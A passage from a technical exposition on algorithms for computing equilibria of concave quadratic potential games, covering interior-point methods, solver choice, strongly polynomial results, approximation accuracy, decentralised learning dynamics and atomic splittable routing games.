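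Y. Fathi compared the ellipsoid method with a specialised pivoting algorithm on random problems of finding the nearest point in a cone, which are convex quadratic programmes. *Polynomially Bounded Algorithms for Some Classes of LCPs* reports that the ellipsoid method was not competitive. Fathi worked in double precision and could not use tolerances as small as the proof requires, so some runs ended with the wrong set of binding constraints. Smaller tolerances made such failures less common, but the amount of computation rose very rapidly. Interior-point methods, which are also polynomial, are now used in practice instead.

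## Interior-point algorithms from Ye and Tse to the present

In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming that could also compete with the simplex method on speed. It stays inside the feasible set and approaches the boundary only in the limit, so unlike the simplex method it does not have to guess which constraints bind. Ye and Tse extended it to convex quadratic programmes in a paper they submitted in 1986 and published in 1989. Sanjiv Kapoor and Pravin Vaidya independently found a similar extension.

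### A step inside an ellipsoid

Ye and Tse minimise a convex quadratic function f(x) subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0. A game fits this form if we set f = −Φ and use slack variables to turn inequalities such as x₁ ≤ 3 into equations such as x₁ + z = 3.

The method starts from a feasible point p whose entries are all positive. Around p, it takes the ellipsoid of points x with

Σ ((x_i − p_i)/p_i)² ≤ β²,

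where β is a fixed number below 1. Inside this ellipsoid, no entry differs from p_i by more than a fraction β of p_i, so none can reach zero. The next point is the one that minimises f over the part of the ellipsoid where Ax = b. This is much easier than the original problem, because one curved constraint replaces all the inequalities and has only one multiplier to search for. Each trial value of the multiplier requires solving one system of linear equations.

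Suppose we minimise x² + 2y² subject to x + y = 1 and x, y ≥ 0, starting from (½, ½). The feasible points have the form (½ + t, ½ − t), where the objective is ¾ − t + 3t². If the ellipsoid has radius β = ¼, a quarter of the largest that fits within x, y ≥ 0, then t can be at most 1/(8√2) ≈ 0.088. The objective decreases up to this limit, so the first step ends near (0.588, 0.412). In the next ellipsoid, x can increase by up to 0.084. Reaching the optimum, (2/3, 1/3), requires an increase of only 0.078, so the second step reaches it exactly.

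If the optimum is on the boundary, the method approaches it but never reaches it. For example, if we minimise x over x ≥ 0 from x = 1 with β = ¼, each step multiplies x by ¾, so x is about 0.003 after 20 steps.

I. I. Dikin proposed this step for linear programmes in 1967 and for convex quadratic programmes in 1980. Monteiro and Wang (1998), in *Trust region affine scaling algorithms for linearly constrained convex and concave programs*, write that the linear version, now called affine scaling, was unknown in the West until the late 1980s. Ye and Tse rediscovered the quadratic version after Karmarkar's work.

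Early proofs that the ellipsoid step converges to an optimum excluded degenerate problems or required β to be extremely small. Monteiro and Tsuchiya later proved convergence for every β between 0 and 1, even for degenerate problems.

The method converges, but this alone does not imply that it runs in polynomial time. If the current multiplier estimates satisfy the dual constraints, a step multiplies the gap between the objective and its minimum by at most 1 − β/√n, where n is the number of variables. But Ye and Tse could not guarantee this condition before the method converges. Steps can also be very short near parts of the boundary that do not contain the minimizer. If the example above starts from (0.001, 0.999), x can grow by at most 25% per step, and the method needs 31 steps instead of 2.

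### Changing coordinates before each step

Ye and Tse obtain a guaranteed rate of progress by applying Karmarkar's projective transformation before each step. The transformation divides every entry by its current value, adds one more coordinate, and rescales the result so that the n + 1 coordinates add up to n + 1:

x̂_i = (n + 1)(x_i/p_i)/σ for i = 1, …, n

x̂_{n+1} = (n + 1)/σ, where σ = 1 + Σ x_j/p_j.

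The current point p always moves to (1, …, 1). In the example, if the current point is (¾, ¼), the optimum moves to (24/29, 36/29, 27/29), or about (0.83, 1.24, 0.93).

In the new coordinates, a step of length β < 1 cannot make any coordinate zero, and every feasible point is less than n + 1 away from the current point. A step of length β towards the optimum therefore covers more than β/(n + 1) of the distance to it, however close p was to the boundary in the old coordinates.

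The transformation can destroy convexity because it involves a division. With one variable and p = 1, the old variable is x = u/v, where u and v are the new coordinates. The linear function 1 − x becomes 1 − u/v, which is not convex. Ye and Tse therefore multiply the objective by the last coordinate, a step they call objective augmentation. In this example the product is v − u, which is linear. They prove that the product is convex whenever the original objective f is convex.

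Suppose for now that the minimum of f is zero. The augmented objective is then also zero at the optimum. Since it is convex, moving a fraction β/(n + 1) of the way to the optimum reduces it by at least that fraction. The algorithm minimises the augmented objective over the whole ball of radius β, so its step reduces the objective by at least as much.

### Counting the iterations

The augmented objective changes from one iteration to the next, so Ye and Tse measure progress with a function of the original variables:

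P(x) = (n + 1) ln f(x) − Σ ln x_i.

They call P a potential function, but it is unrelated to the potential of a game. Its first term rewards a lower objective, and its second penalises points near the boundary.

In each iteration, the fall in the augmented objective lowers P by at least β, and the move away from the centre raises P by at most β²/(2(1 − β)²). With β = 0.3, P therefore falls by at least 0.3 − 0.092 = 0.208. For any β between 0.27 and 0.36, P falls by at least 0.2.

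Ye and Tse assume that no variable exceeds 2^L, which limits how far the second term of P can fall, so f must approach zero if P keeps falling. After at most 45L(n + 1) iterations, f is below 2^(−4L), which is small enough that the current point can be rounded to an exact solution.

Ye and Tse remove the assumption that the minimum of f is zero by using the dual problem, which turns multipliers into lower bounds on f. The best lower bound equals the minimum of f, so f minus the lower bound has a minimum of zero. The algorithm minimises this difference over the original variables and the multipliers together.

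Ye and Tse's algorithm takes O(Ln) iterations of O(Ln³) arithmetic operations each, for a total of O(L²n⁴). This equals the bound they give for the ellipsoid method of Kozlov and colleagues. Kapoor and Vaidya's version has a smaller bound, partly because it updates the previous iteration's calculations instead of repeating them.

Ye and Tse explain why their algorithm and the ellipsoid method perform so differently despite having the same bound. Both use a shrinking ellipsoid, but Ye and Tse's contains the solutions of the dual problem, and P is the logarithm of its volume plus a constant. Each iteration removes at least 18% of the volume, regardless of the number of variables, whereas a cut in the ellipsoid method removes less as that number grows. In the worst case this advantage disappears, because an iteration takes about n times as much computation as a cut. But the interior-point algorithm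 starts with a much smaller ellipsoid and can take longer steps than the proof requires. On a group of test problems, it reached six-digit accuracy in about 20 iterations, regardless of problem size.

### Following the central path

Most later interior-point algorithms are path-following methods. For a game, they add a logarithmic reward to the potential for staying away from each constraint, and maximise

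Φ(x) + τ Σ ln g_j(x),

where g_j(x) is the slack in constraint j and τ is a positive number. Each τ gives a different maximiser, and together these points form the central path, which leads to an equilibrium as τ approaches zero.

In the three-firm example, the slacks are x₁, x₂, x₃ and 3 − x₁. The maximisers are as follows.

| τ | Outputs | τ/(3 − x₁) | τ/x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.34, 2.77, 0.48) | 1.50 | 2.07 |
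| 0.1 | (2.86, 2.56, 0.06) | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| 0.01 | (2.981, 2.508, 0.007) | 0.53 | 1.50 |
| Limit as τ → 0 | (3, 2.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The last two columns approach the multipliers on firm 1's capacity and on x₃ ≥ 0, so the method computes the multipliers along with the outputs and doesn't require a guess about which constraints bind.

A point on the path also comes with a bound on its error. At such a point x, the slope of Φ balances the slope of the logarithms. For any feasible z, concavity then gives

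Φ(z) − Φ(x) ≤ ∇Φ(x)ᵀ(z − x) = τ Σ (1 − g_j(z)/g_j(x)) ≤ mτ,

where m is the number of inequalities. With four inequalities and τ = 0.01, Φ is within 0.04 of its maximum.

The algorithm approximates these points. Each time it lowers τ a little, it takes a Newton step, which solves linear equations that approximate the new optimality conditions near the current point. If τ falls by a fraction proportional to 1/√n each time, one Newton step is enough to stay close to the path. In 1989 Monteiro and Adler used this approach to solve convex quadratic programmes in O(√n L) iterations and O(n³L) operations, a factor of nL below Ye and Tse's bound. Practical solvers lower τ much faster, often by a factor of ten at a time.

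In 2019, Cohen, Lee and Song reduced the running time for linear programmes further, so that each extra digit of accuracy takes roughly as long as multiplying two n × n matrices. In *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026) describe interior-point methods as the fastest for general linear programmes among algorithms whose running time depends on L.

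### Choosing a solver

An interior-point solver such as MOSEK is a good default for medium and large games. It usually needs a few dozen iterations and can reach high accuracy. Most of its time goes into solving linear equations, so its speed depends on how many of their coefficients are zero.

Adding a variable to the programme can greatly reduce the number of non-zero coefficients. With 10,000 firms in one market, every firm affects every other, so Q has 100 million non-zero entries. If we add total output s as a variable, with the constraint s = Σx_i, the quadratic part of the potential contains only the squares of s and of each firm's output. It then has 10,001 coefficients, and the constraint has another 10,001.

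Active-set solvers such as qpOASES suit games with up to perhaps a thousand variables, especially if we solve many similar versions. They guess which constraints bind and correct the guess as they go. In the three-firm game, suppose we start from (2, 2, 0) and guess that only x₃ = 0 binds. Solving the equations gives (10/3, 7/3, 0), but firm 1 reaches its capacity before we get there. Adding the constraint x₁ = 3 gives (3, 2.5, 0), which is the solution because the multipliers have the right signs. If firm 2's unit cost then falls from 2 to 1.8, the same constraints still bind, and one more solve gives (3, 2.6, 0). An interior-point solver benefits less from knowing the old solution, because that solution lies on the boundary. Active-set methods are usually fast, although their worst-case running time is exponential.

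For very large games that need only a few digits of accuracy, a first-order method may be the only practical choice, because it uses the slope of the potential and doesn't solve a large system of equations. The simplest version moves a short distance uphill and then resets any output that violates its bounds. In the three-firm game, starting from zero with steps of ¼ times the slope, it reaches (3, 2.43, 0) after four steps, and each later step halves the remaining error.

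Progress is slower when the curvature of the potential differs greatly between directions. With 1,000 firms, the eigenvalues of Q are 1,001 and 1. The step must be short enough for the larger eigenvalue, so an error in how total output divides among the firms shrinks by only about 0.1% per step. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy then takes about 2,300 steps. Accelerated methods need the square root of that number, up to a constant factor. OSQP, a widely used first-order solver, instead solves linear equations with the same matrix at almost every step, so it can reuse most of the computation.

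When a game has many equilibria, the choice of solver also affects which one we get. In the garden game, where any contributions that add up to 1 are an equilibrium, a path-following method converges to (½, ½) because of the logarithms. The first-order method also finds (½, ½) when it starts at (0, 0), but it finds (0.7, 0.3) when it starts at (0.4, 0).

### Strongly polynomial algorithms

All the bounds so far depend on L. In his 1998 list of problems for the next century, Stephen Smale asked whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning one whose number of operations is independent of L. Dadush and colleagues still described the question as open in October 2026.

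By then, researchers knew that path-following methods could not provide such an algorithm. These methods move in a straight line at each iteration, so they trace a chain of straight segments near the central path. Allamigeon, Benchimol, Gaubert and Joswig constructed linear programmes for which every such chain needs exponentially many segments. Later work extended this result from the logarithmic barrier to many other barrier functions. Since linear programmes are convex quadratic programmes, the same limit applies to path-following methods for games.

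*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026. According to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026), an unnamed internal model produced the algorithm along with other results, and the proofs are machine-checked.

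The same batch disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerned the number of edges needed to travel between two corners of a polyhedron. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this rules out a polynomial bound for any simplex method that moves only from corner to corner along edges. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because real simplex software does not work that way. For example, it often perturbs the constraints slightly, and simplex methods that do this can run in polynomial time.

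The new algorithm solves every linear programme, including several that arise in games, in strongly polynomial time. It can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, test whether a concave quadratic potential has a maximum, and, once we know one maximiser, choose among all of them by a linear criterion.

The result concerns only linear programmes. The optimality conditions of a linear programme can be written as linear inequalities, one of which requires the objective to equal its dual bound. In a quadratic programme, that condition contains the quadratic term xᵀQx, so the new algorithm does not apply directly.

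Cui, Li and Miao (2026), in *Extending Tardos's Theorem to Separable Convex Quadratic Programming*, point out that a system Bx = d with x ≥ 0 has a solution exactly when the minimum of ½‖Bx − d‖² over x ≥ 0 is zero. A strongly polynomial algorithm for all convex quadratic programmes would therefore also solve linear programmes in strongly polynomial time.

Their own theorem, from October 2026, covers separable programmes, in which the objective contains squares of single variables but no products of different variables. They solve these exactly, and the number of operations depends only on the dimensions and the size of the integer coefficients on the left-hand sides of the constraints, not on the number of digits in the objective or the right-hand sides.

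The algorithm gradually identifies variables whose constraint x_i ≥ 0 has a multiplier of zero:

1. It drops the constraints x_i ≥ 0 that it already knows have zero multipliers. Two linear programmes and a system of linear equations then give a box that must contain an optimum of the remaining problem.
2. It replaces the objective's coefficients with short whole numbers that rank the points of a fine grid in the box in the same order. It solves the shortened problem with the algorithm of Kozlov and colleagues, which gives a point within a known distance ε of an optimum.
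3. If a variable is larger than ε at that point, it must be positive at the optimum, so its multiplier is zero. At least one new variable passes this test in each round, so the number of rounds is at most the number of variables.
4. When the box shrinks to a single point, two more linear programmes give an exact solution and its multipliers.

GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, discovered the construction in step 2.

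The theorem applies to firms that compete in one market with a linear price. If we make total output s a variable, their potential is separable, and every coefficient on the left-hand side of the constraints is 0, 1 or −1. We can therefore compute the exact equilibrium in a number of operations that depends only on the number of firms, not on the number of digits in their costs and capacities. Cui and colleagues use the same technique for several kinds of traffic that share a network.

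Any concave quadratic potential becomes separable if we add enough variables, because we can use elimination to write xᵀQx as a sum of squares. But the interaction coefficients then appear in the constraints that define the new variables, and the number of operations depends on how many digits those coefficients have.

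## How accurate the computed equilibrium is

Most solvers stop at a point where the potential Φ is close to its maximum but not equal to it. Such a point is an ε-equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy. It may still be far from any exact equilibrium. Some ε-equilibria also have a potential far below the maximum.

### What a small gap in the potential guarantees

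If Φ(x) is within ε of its maximum over X, a player who switches strategy alone can gain at most ε, because the switch raises Φ by the same amount as that player's payoff. In a weighted potential game, player i can gain at most ε/w_i.

In the three-firm game, the central-path point with τ = 0.01 has Φ within 0.04 of its maximum, so no firm can gain more than 0.04 by changing only its own strategy. The largest such gain is about 0.01.

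We can bound ε without knowing the maximum of Φ. At the computed point x, we solve one linear programme per player to find the strategy z_i that maximises ∇_i u_i(x)ᵀ(z_i − x_i), the player's gain if the payoff kept its slope at x. Because Φ is concave, the sum of these linearised gains is at least the gap between Φ(x) and the maximum. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, call this sum the KKT gap.

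The KKT gap can overestimate the error. In the two-firm game, where outputs lie between 0 and 6, suppose a solver returns (4.9, 2.1) instead of (5, 2). Each firm could gain 0.0025 by changing only its own output, and Φ is 0.01 below its maximum, but the KKT gap is 0.32.

### How far away the equilibrium can be

*FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes weak approximations, where no player can gain much by changing strategy, from strong approximations, which are close to an exact equilibrium. A solver that guarantees Φ is close to its optimum gives a weak approximation. To get a strong one, we also need to know how sharply Φ curves.

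Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of Q, and suppose it is positive. For the maximiser x* and any other feasible x,

Φ(x) = Φ(x*) + ∇Φ(x*)ᵀ(x − x*) − ½(x − x*)ᵀQ(x − x*).

The middle term is at most zero because x* is a maximiser, and the last is at most −½μ‖x − x*‖². So if Φ(x) is within ε of the maximum,

‖x − x*‖ ≤ √(2ε/μ).

With μ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the distance can be as large as 0.014. Because of the square root, each extra digit of accuracy in the strategies requires two more digits in Φ. To guarantee a distance of 10⁻⁶ this way, we would need ε = 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, about the size of the rounding error in Φ when Φ is in the tens.

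A small μ also magnifies errors in the data. Suppose two players have payoffs x_i − ½x_i² − 0.99x₁x₂. The eigenvalues of Q are 0.01 and 1.99, and both players choose about 0.503 in equilibrium. If the linear coefficients are really 1.001 and 0.999 instead of 1 and 1, the equilibrium is about (0.603, 0.403). A 0.1% error in the data therefore moves each strategy by about 20%, and a more accurate solver would not correct this. The strategies sum to 1.005 in both cases, so a modeller could report the total with confidence but not each player's share.

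### A stable-looking point far from equilibrium

The bound on players' gains does not work in reverse. Suppose two players choose x and y between 0 and 2, and both receive

−10(x − y)² + x + y.

Both players want high numbers, but choosing different ones sharply lowers their payoffs. At (0, 0), a player who moves alone to d gains d − 10d², which is at most 0.025, reached at d = 0.05. Yet the only equilibrium is (2, 2), where each player receives 4 instead of 0.

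The point (0, 0) is a 0.025-equilibrium even though its potential is 4 below the maximum. If we replace the coefficient 10 with 1,000, the most a player can gain by deviating from (0, 0) falls to 0.00025, but the equilibrium stays at (2, 2). So no single tolerance on the players' gains can guarantee, for every game, that the computed point is close to an equilibrium.

This shows a weakness in the last step of the procedure, which checks the answer by computing best responses. With a tolerance of 0.03, that check would accept (0, 0), while a check on the KKT gap would reject it. Each player's payoff has slope 1 at (0, 0) and each player could move by 2, so the KKT gap is 4, which is exactly how far Φ is below its maximum.

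Solving the programme accurately also avoids the problem in this game, even though the smallest eigenvalue of Q is zero and the distance bound does not apply. If Φ is at least 4 − ε, then x + y is at least 4 − ε. Neither x nor y can exceed 2, so (x, y) is within ε of (2, 2).

### Replacing continuous strategies by a grid

Modellers sometimes replace each player's continuous strategy set with a grid so that they can use algorithms for finite games. This can create equilibria that the original game does not have. Suppose the players in the last example can choose only 0, 1 or 2. If only one player moves away from (0, 0) or (1, 1), that player's payoff falls by at least 9. The points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) are then all equilibria, with payoffs of 0, 2 and 4.

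A finer grid helps only if its spacing is small enough. With spacing h, a player who alone moves up one step from a diagonal point gains h − 10h², which is positive only if h is below 0.1. If the coefficient were 1,000 instead of 10, h would have to be below 0.001, so each player would need more than 2,000 options.

The number of joint choices also grows quickly. With a spacing of 0.05, each player has 41 options, and ten players have about 10¹⁶ joint choices. Lee and Baldick used such a grid to model an electricity market. *Computing Nash Equilibria for Integer Programming Games* (Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso, 2020) describes the resulting trade-off between a good approximation and the time it takes to find an equilibrium.

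Strict concavity does not prevent false equilibria. If the two firms in the original example can make only whole units, they have three equilibria instead of one.

| Outputs | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 7 | 20 | 6 | 38 |
| (5, 2) | 7 | 25 | 4 | 39 |
| (6, 1) | 7 | 30 | 2 | 38 |

At (4, 3), firm 1 would ideally make 4.5 units and firm 2 would make 2.5. For each firm, the whole numbers on either side of its ideal are equally profitable, so neither has a reason to change its output.

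*Discrete Concavity for Potential Games* (Ui, 2006) gives a condition that rules out such extra equilibria when each strategy is a whole number. The condition applies to any two joint choices that are two unit steps apart. If Φ differs between them, at least one choice that is one step from both must have a higher Φ than the lower of the two. If Φ is the same at both, at least one such choice must have a Φ at least as high. Under this condition, every equilibrium maximises Φ. The two firms' game fails the condition because the choices one step from both (4, 3) and (5, 2) are (4, 2) and (5, 3), and Φ is 38 at each, no higher than at (4, 3).

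### When strategies really are whole numbers

Some decisions, such as whether to open a plant, are discrete in reality. Any maximiser of the potential is still an equilibrium, but finding one can be much harder.

The earlier subset-sum game shows why maximising concave quadratics over whole numbers is hard. If each x_i must be 0 or 1, S is the total of the chosen numbers, and the potential mS − S²/2 can reach m²/2 exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target m. A fast method for such problems would therefore solve an NP-complete problem quickly.

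The difficulty comes from the number of integer variables. *Convex quadratic sets and the complexity of mixed integer convex quadratic programming* (Del Pia, 2023) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time if this number, p, is fixed, however many continuous variables there are. The algorithm repeatedly tests whether Φ can reach a given value at a point whose first p entries are whole numbers. For each test, it constructs two ellipsoids with the same centre, one inside the set of possible values of those p entries and one around it. The outer ellipsoid is at most 4⌈√p⌉³ times as large as the inner one in each direction. If the inner ellipsoid is large, it must contain a whole-number point. If it is small, the set is thin in some direction, so a limited number of parallel slices contain all its whole-number points, and the algorithm searches each slice in the same way with one fewer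 integer variable.

Many practical instances are much easier than the worst case. Carvalho and colleagues tested a lot-sizing game in which firms sell the same good over several periods. Each firm decides how much to make, store and sell, and pays a fixed set-up cost, modelled with a binary variable, in every period it produces. The price in each period falls linearly with total sales, and the game has a potential.

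The experiments compared maximising the potential with two general methods on 80 random instances, ten for each of eight sizes, with two or three firms and 10 to 100 periods. The general methods keep a short list of strategies for each firm, find an equilibrium among those, and add a better response whenever some firm has one. All three methods solved every instance. With three firms and 100 periods, which means 300 set-up decisions, maximising the potential took 0.07 seconds on average, while the general methods took 1.28 and 1.56 seconds. These instances had no capacity limits or storage costs, so a firm's best response could be computed in polynomial time. The results could differ for harder versions of the game.

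Maximising the potential returns only one equilibrium, while the general methods can find others from different starting points. Carvalho and colleagues give an example with one period, a price of 15 minus total output, a set-up cost of 15 and no other costs. They list two equilibria, in which one firm makes 7.5 units and the other stays out, but omit a third, in which both firms make 5 units and earn 10 each. Maximising the potential finds this third equilibrium because its potential is 45, compared with 41.25 for the other two.

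### Concave potentials that are not quadratic

With a quadratic potential and linear constraints, we can remove the remaining error by rounding to an exact rational solution. Rounding to a rational solution cannot remove the error for 2x − x³/3 on [0, 2], which, like the cubic in the earlier example, peaks at the irrational point √2. Ordinary models of competing firms can also have irrational equilibria. For example, if two firms sell at a price of 1 minus their total output and each has a cost of x³/3 for making x units, each makes (√13 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.303 units in equilibrium.

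A computer can only approximate such a point in decimals, but convex programming does this efficiently. Under standard conditions, the time it takes to bring Φ within ε of its maximum grows only with the number of digits in ε. For example, using Newton's method to maximize 2x − x³/3, starting from 1, gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216, which is within 0.000003 of √2.

This covers a wide range of markets. Abolhassani and colleagues show that competition between firms in a network of markets is a potential game whenever prices are linear, whatever the firms' costs, and that the potential is concave if the costs are convex.

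The distance bound also holds if μ is a lower bound on the curvature of Φ throughout the strategy set. For example, the curvature of Φ(x) = 2x − x³/3 is at least 2 on [1, 2], so if Φ(x) is within 10⁻¹² of its maximum, x is within 10⁻⁶ of √2.

Strong approximation, which means finding a point close to an exact solution, is much harder in general. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that computing an exact equilibrium of a concave game, where each payoff need only be concave in the player's own strategy, is FIXP-complete. FIXP contains problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations. On an ordinary computer, such problems correspond to strong approximation, whereas PPAD typically covers finding points that only nearly satisfy the equilibrium conditions.

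### When strategies are functions of time

In many games, players act repeatedly and their actions change a shared state, such as a stock of fish or the temperature of a building. In an open-loop strategy, a player fixes the actions for all dates at the start. In a closed-loop strategy, the player fixes a rule that gives an action for each state.

If time moves in steps, the state responds linearly and costs are quadratic, open-loop plans form an ordinary quadratic game with one entry per date. But the symmetry test becomes harder to pass. Suppose two flatmates heat a building on two days, and the heat from the first day remains on the second. Flatmate 1 supplies x₁ and x₂, and flatmate 2 supplies y₁ and y₂. If flatmate 1 cares only about the first day and flatmate 2 only about the second, their payoffs are

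−(x₁ + y₁ − 20)² and −(x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂ − 20)².

Every entry of Q₂₁ is 2, but Q₁₂ has a 2 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, so no weights can make them match. Weights would be enough if both flatmates cared about the two days in the same proportions.

Hao and Shi (2026), in *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, similarly attribute the general difficulty to players' different costs and the shared state that links all their actions. They use a looser kind of potential: when one player changes strategy, the change in the potential may differ from the change in that player's cost by up to α. Strategies that bring this potential within ε of its optimum form an (α + ε)-equilibrium. More computation reduces ε but not α. According to *An α-potential game framework for N-player dynamic games* (2024), many dynamic games without an exact potential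 have one of this looser kind.

Closed-loop strategies also remove the quadratic form. Suppose flatmate i supplies k_i times the current temperature shortfall s. After one step the shortfall is (1 − k₁ − k₂)s, so flatmate 1 next supplies k₁(1 − k₁ − k₂)s. A quadratic heating cost then has degree 4 in the players' choices k₁ and k₂.

In continuous time, a strategy is a function of time, so the programme has infinitely many variables. If an exact potential exists, a single optimal control problem can replace the programme. *On the Upper Bound of Near Potential Differential Games* (2023) describes this for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Prasad and Reddy (2020), in *Open-loop potential difference games with inequality constraints*, give conditions for such a reduction in discrete time when the players face inequality constraints.

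### When no one holds all the payoffs

So far, someone has had to collect every player's payoff in one programme. This may be impossible if firms refuse to reveal their costs, but the players can sometimes maximise Φ without knowing what it is.

In the simplest method, players take turns switching to their best responses. Each switch raises Φ by the mover's gain, so if players move only when they can gain at least ε, the number of moves is at most the initial gap between Φ and its maximum, divided by ε. Starting from zero output, the two firms move to (6, 1.5), then (5.25, 1.875), and each further round cuts the error in firm 1's output to a quarter of its previous value.

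Progress is slower when players must keep their numbers close together. In the game with payoff −10(x − y)² + x + y, each best response is 0.05 above the other player's number, so the players need 41 moves to climb from (0, 0) to (2, 2). If the coefficient is 1,000 instead of 10, they need 4,001 moves. In either game, players who ignore gains below 0.03 never leave (0, 0).

Players who all respond at once may never reach an equilibrium. Suppose three firms have no costs and sell at a price of 10 minus total output, so the equilibrium is 2.5 units each. Starting from zero, each firm makes 5 units, then each responds to its rivals' 10 units by making nothing, and the cycle repeats.

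Moving only part of the way solves this problem. If each of n players moves 1/n of the way to a best response, the new point is the average of the n points they would reach if each moved fully while the others stayed put. Because Φ is concave, it rises by at least 1/n of the players' total gains from those separate moves. With this rule, the three firms make 1.67 units each, then 2.22, then 2.41, and the error shrinks by two thirds each time.

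Gradient methods need even less information. Each player moves a short distance in the direction that raises their own payoff, and together these moves follow the slope of Φ. A firm can work out its slope from the market price, its output and its costs if it knows how strongly its output affects the price. But a safe step length depends on the largest eigenvalue of Q, which the players may not know.

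Regret matching needs no step length. It applies to players who choose among finitely many actions, possibly at random. A player's regret for an action is how much more they would have earned by always choosing it. In each round, the player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets, so regrets of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 3/4, 1/4 and 0. A variant, regret matching⁺, resets negative regrets to zero after every round.

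Anagnostides and colleagues proved that this small change can make an exponential difference in potential games, even when the potential is not concave. In their analysis of regret matching⁺, players update in turn, and only if they can gain more than ε. An update raises the player's payoff, and therefore Φ, by at least the square of the available gain, divided by the player's total regret. With m actions and payoffs that vary by at most 1, total regret after T rounds is at most m√T. If in every round some player could gain more than ε, Φ would rise by at least ε²√T/m in total. Since Φ can rise by at most its range R, the players reach an ε-equilibrium within about (mR)²/ε⁴ rounds.

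With ten actions, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 10 billion rounds. Discounting past regrets keeps the regrets small and improves the bound to order 1/ε². If players shrink their past regrets by a quarter each round, the bound falls to about 200,000 rounds.

Ordinary regret matching can take exponentially many rounds to reach an equilibrium, even when two players always receive the same payoff. If an action has a regret of −1,000 and then starts earning 1 more per round than the player's current action, the player does not play it for 1,000 rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues construct games in which these delays keep growing.

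If the potential is concave, averaging the strategies over time removes this danger. Suppose each player divides a fixed budget among m projects and treats the slope of their payoff in each project as that project's earnings. The players' total regret bounds the sum over all rounds of the gap between Φ and its maximum. By concavity, Φ at the average strategies is at least as high as the average of Φ. So if the slopes of each player's payoff differ by at most 1 between projects, Φ at the average strategies of n players is within n√(m/T) of its maximum after T rounds. For two players and ten projects, 400,000 rounds guarantee a 0.01-equilibrium with either version of regret matching.

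## Routing games with linear delays

Several freight companies send goods across the same network, and each link becomes slower or more expensive as its total traffic grows. Each company can divide its shipment among several routes and wants to minimise its own cost. This routing game is called "atomic" because each player controls a noticeable share of the traffic, and "splittable" because players can divide what they send. In Rosenthal's congestion games, by contrast, each player must choose a single option.

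Player i must send d_i units from an origin to a destination. The player sends x_ie units over link e, and the total traffic on that link is x_e. Each unit on link e incurs a delay c_e(x_e), so player i's cost is Σ_e x_ie c_e(x_e). At every junction other than the origin and destination, the amount flowing in must equal the amount flowing out. These constraints are linear, so each player's strategy set is a polyhedron.

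It helps to use links rather than routes as the variables. A chain of 30 junctions with two parallel links between neighbouring junctions has about 60 links but more than 500 million routes.

When traffic consists of many small users, such as commuters, no single user's choice noticeably affects the delays. In a Wardrop equilibrium, which Wardrop described in 1952, all routes in use between two points have the same delay, and no unused route between them is faster.

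### The potential

Suppose the delay on link e is a_e x_e + b_e, where a_e and b_e are not negative. If player i sends slightly more over the link, the player's cost rises at the rate

a_e x_e + b_e + a_e x_ie.

The first two terms are the delay that the extra traffic suffers. The last is the additional delay it causes to the player's other traffic on the link. If player j sends more over the link, this rate rises by a_e per unit, and player i's traffic has the same effect on player j's rate. The game therefore passes the symmetry test, and it has the exact potential

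P(x) = Σ_e [ (a_e/2)(x_e² + Σ_i x_ie²) + b_e x_e ].

Players here minimise costs, so we minimise P, which is −Φ in the notation of the earlier sections. P is convex on every network, because its quadratic part is a sum of squares with non-negative coefficients. *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, 2009) introduced this potential function for freight competition, and adapted it to networks that companies share with small users by leaving the small users out of the sum Σ_i x_ie².

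If every a_e is positive, P is strictly convex and there is only one equilibrium. If some delays are constant, there may be several equilibria, but each player's cost is the same in all of them.

### Two players and two links

Two players each send one unit of traffic between the same two points. Link A's delay equals its traffic, and link B's delay is always 2. If the players send y₁ and y₂ over link A, player 1's total delay is y₁(y₁ + y₂) + 2(1 − y₁), which is lowest when 2y₁ + y₂ = 2. Player 2's condition is the same with the roles reversed, so each sends 2/3 over link A. The total delay for both players is (4/3)² + 2 × 2/3 = 28/9.

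Small users would all take link A, because its delay never exceeds 2. The total delay would then be 4. The lowest possible total is 3, with one unit on each link.

When K identical players divide the traffic equally, the potential becomes Σ_e [ (a_e/2)(1 + 1/K)x_e² + b_e x_e ]. With one player this is the total delay, and as K grows it approaches the function that a Wardrop equilibrium minimises.

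| Who controls the 2 units | Traffic on link A | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One player | 1 | 3 |
| Two players | 1.33 | 3.11 |
| Ten players | 1.82 | 3.67 |
| Countless small users | 2 | 4 |

Large players do better here because each accounts for the delay it causes its own traffic. Cominetti and colleagues prove that dividing the same traffic among more identical players never lowers total delay. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, compare players of any size with small users. If everyone shares an origin and a destination, and the network consists of links joined end to end or side by side, total delay is never higher at the atomic equilibrium than at the Wardrop equilibrium.

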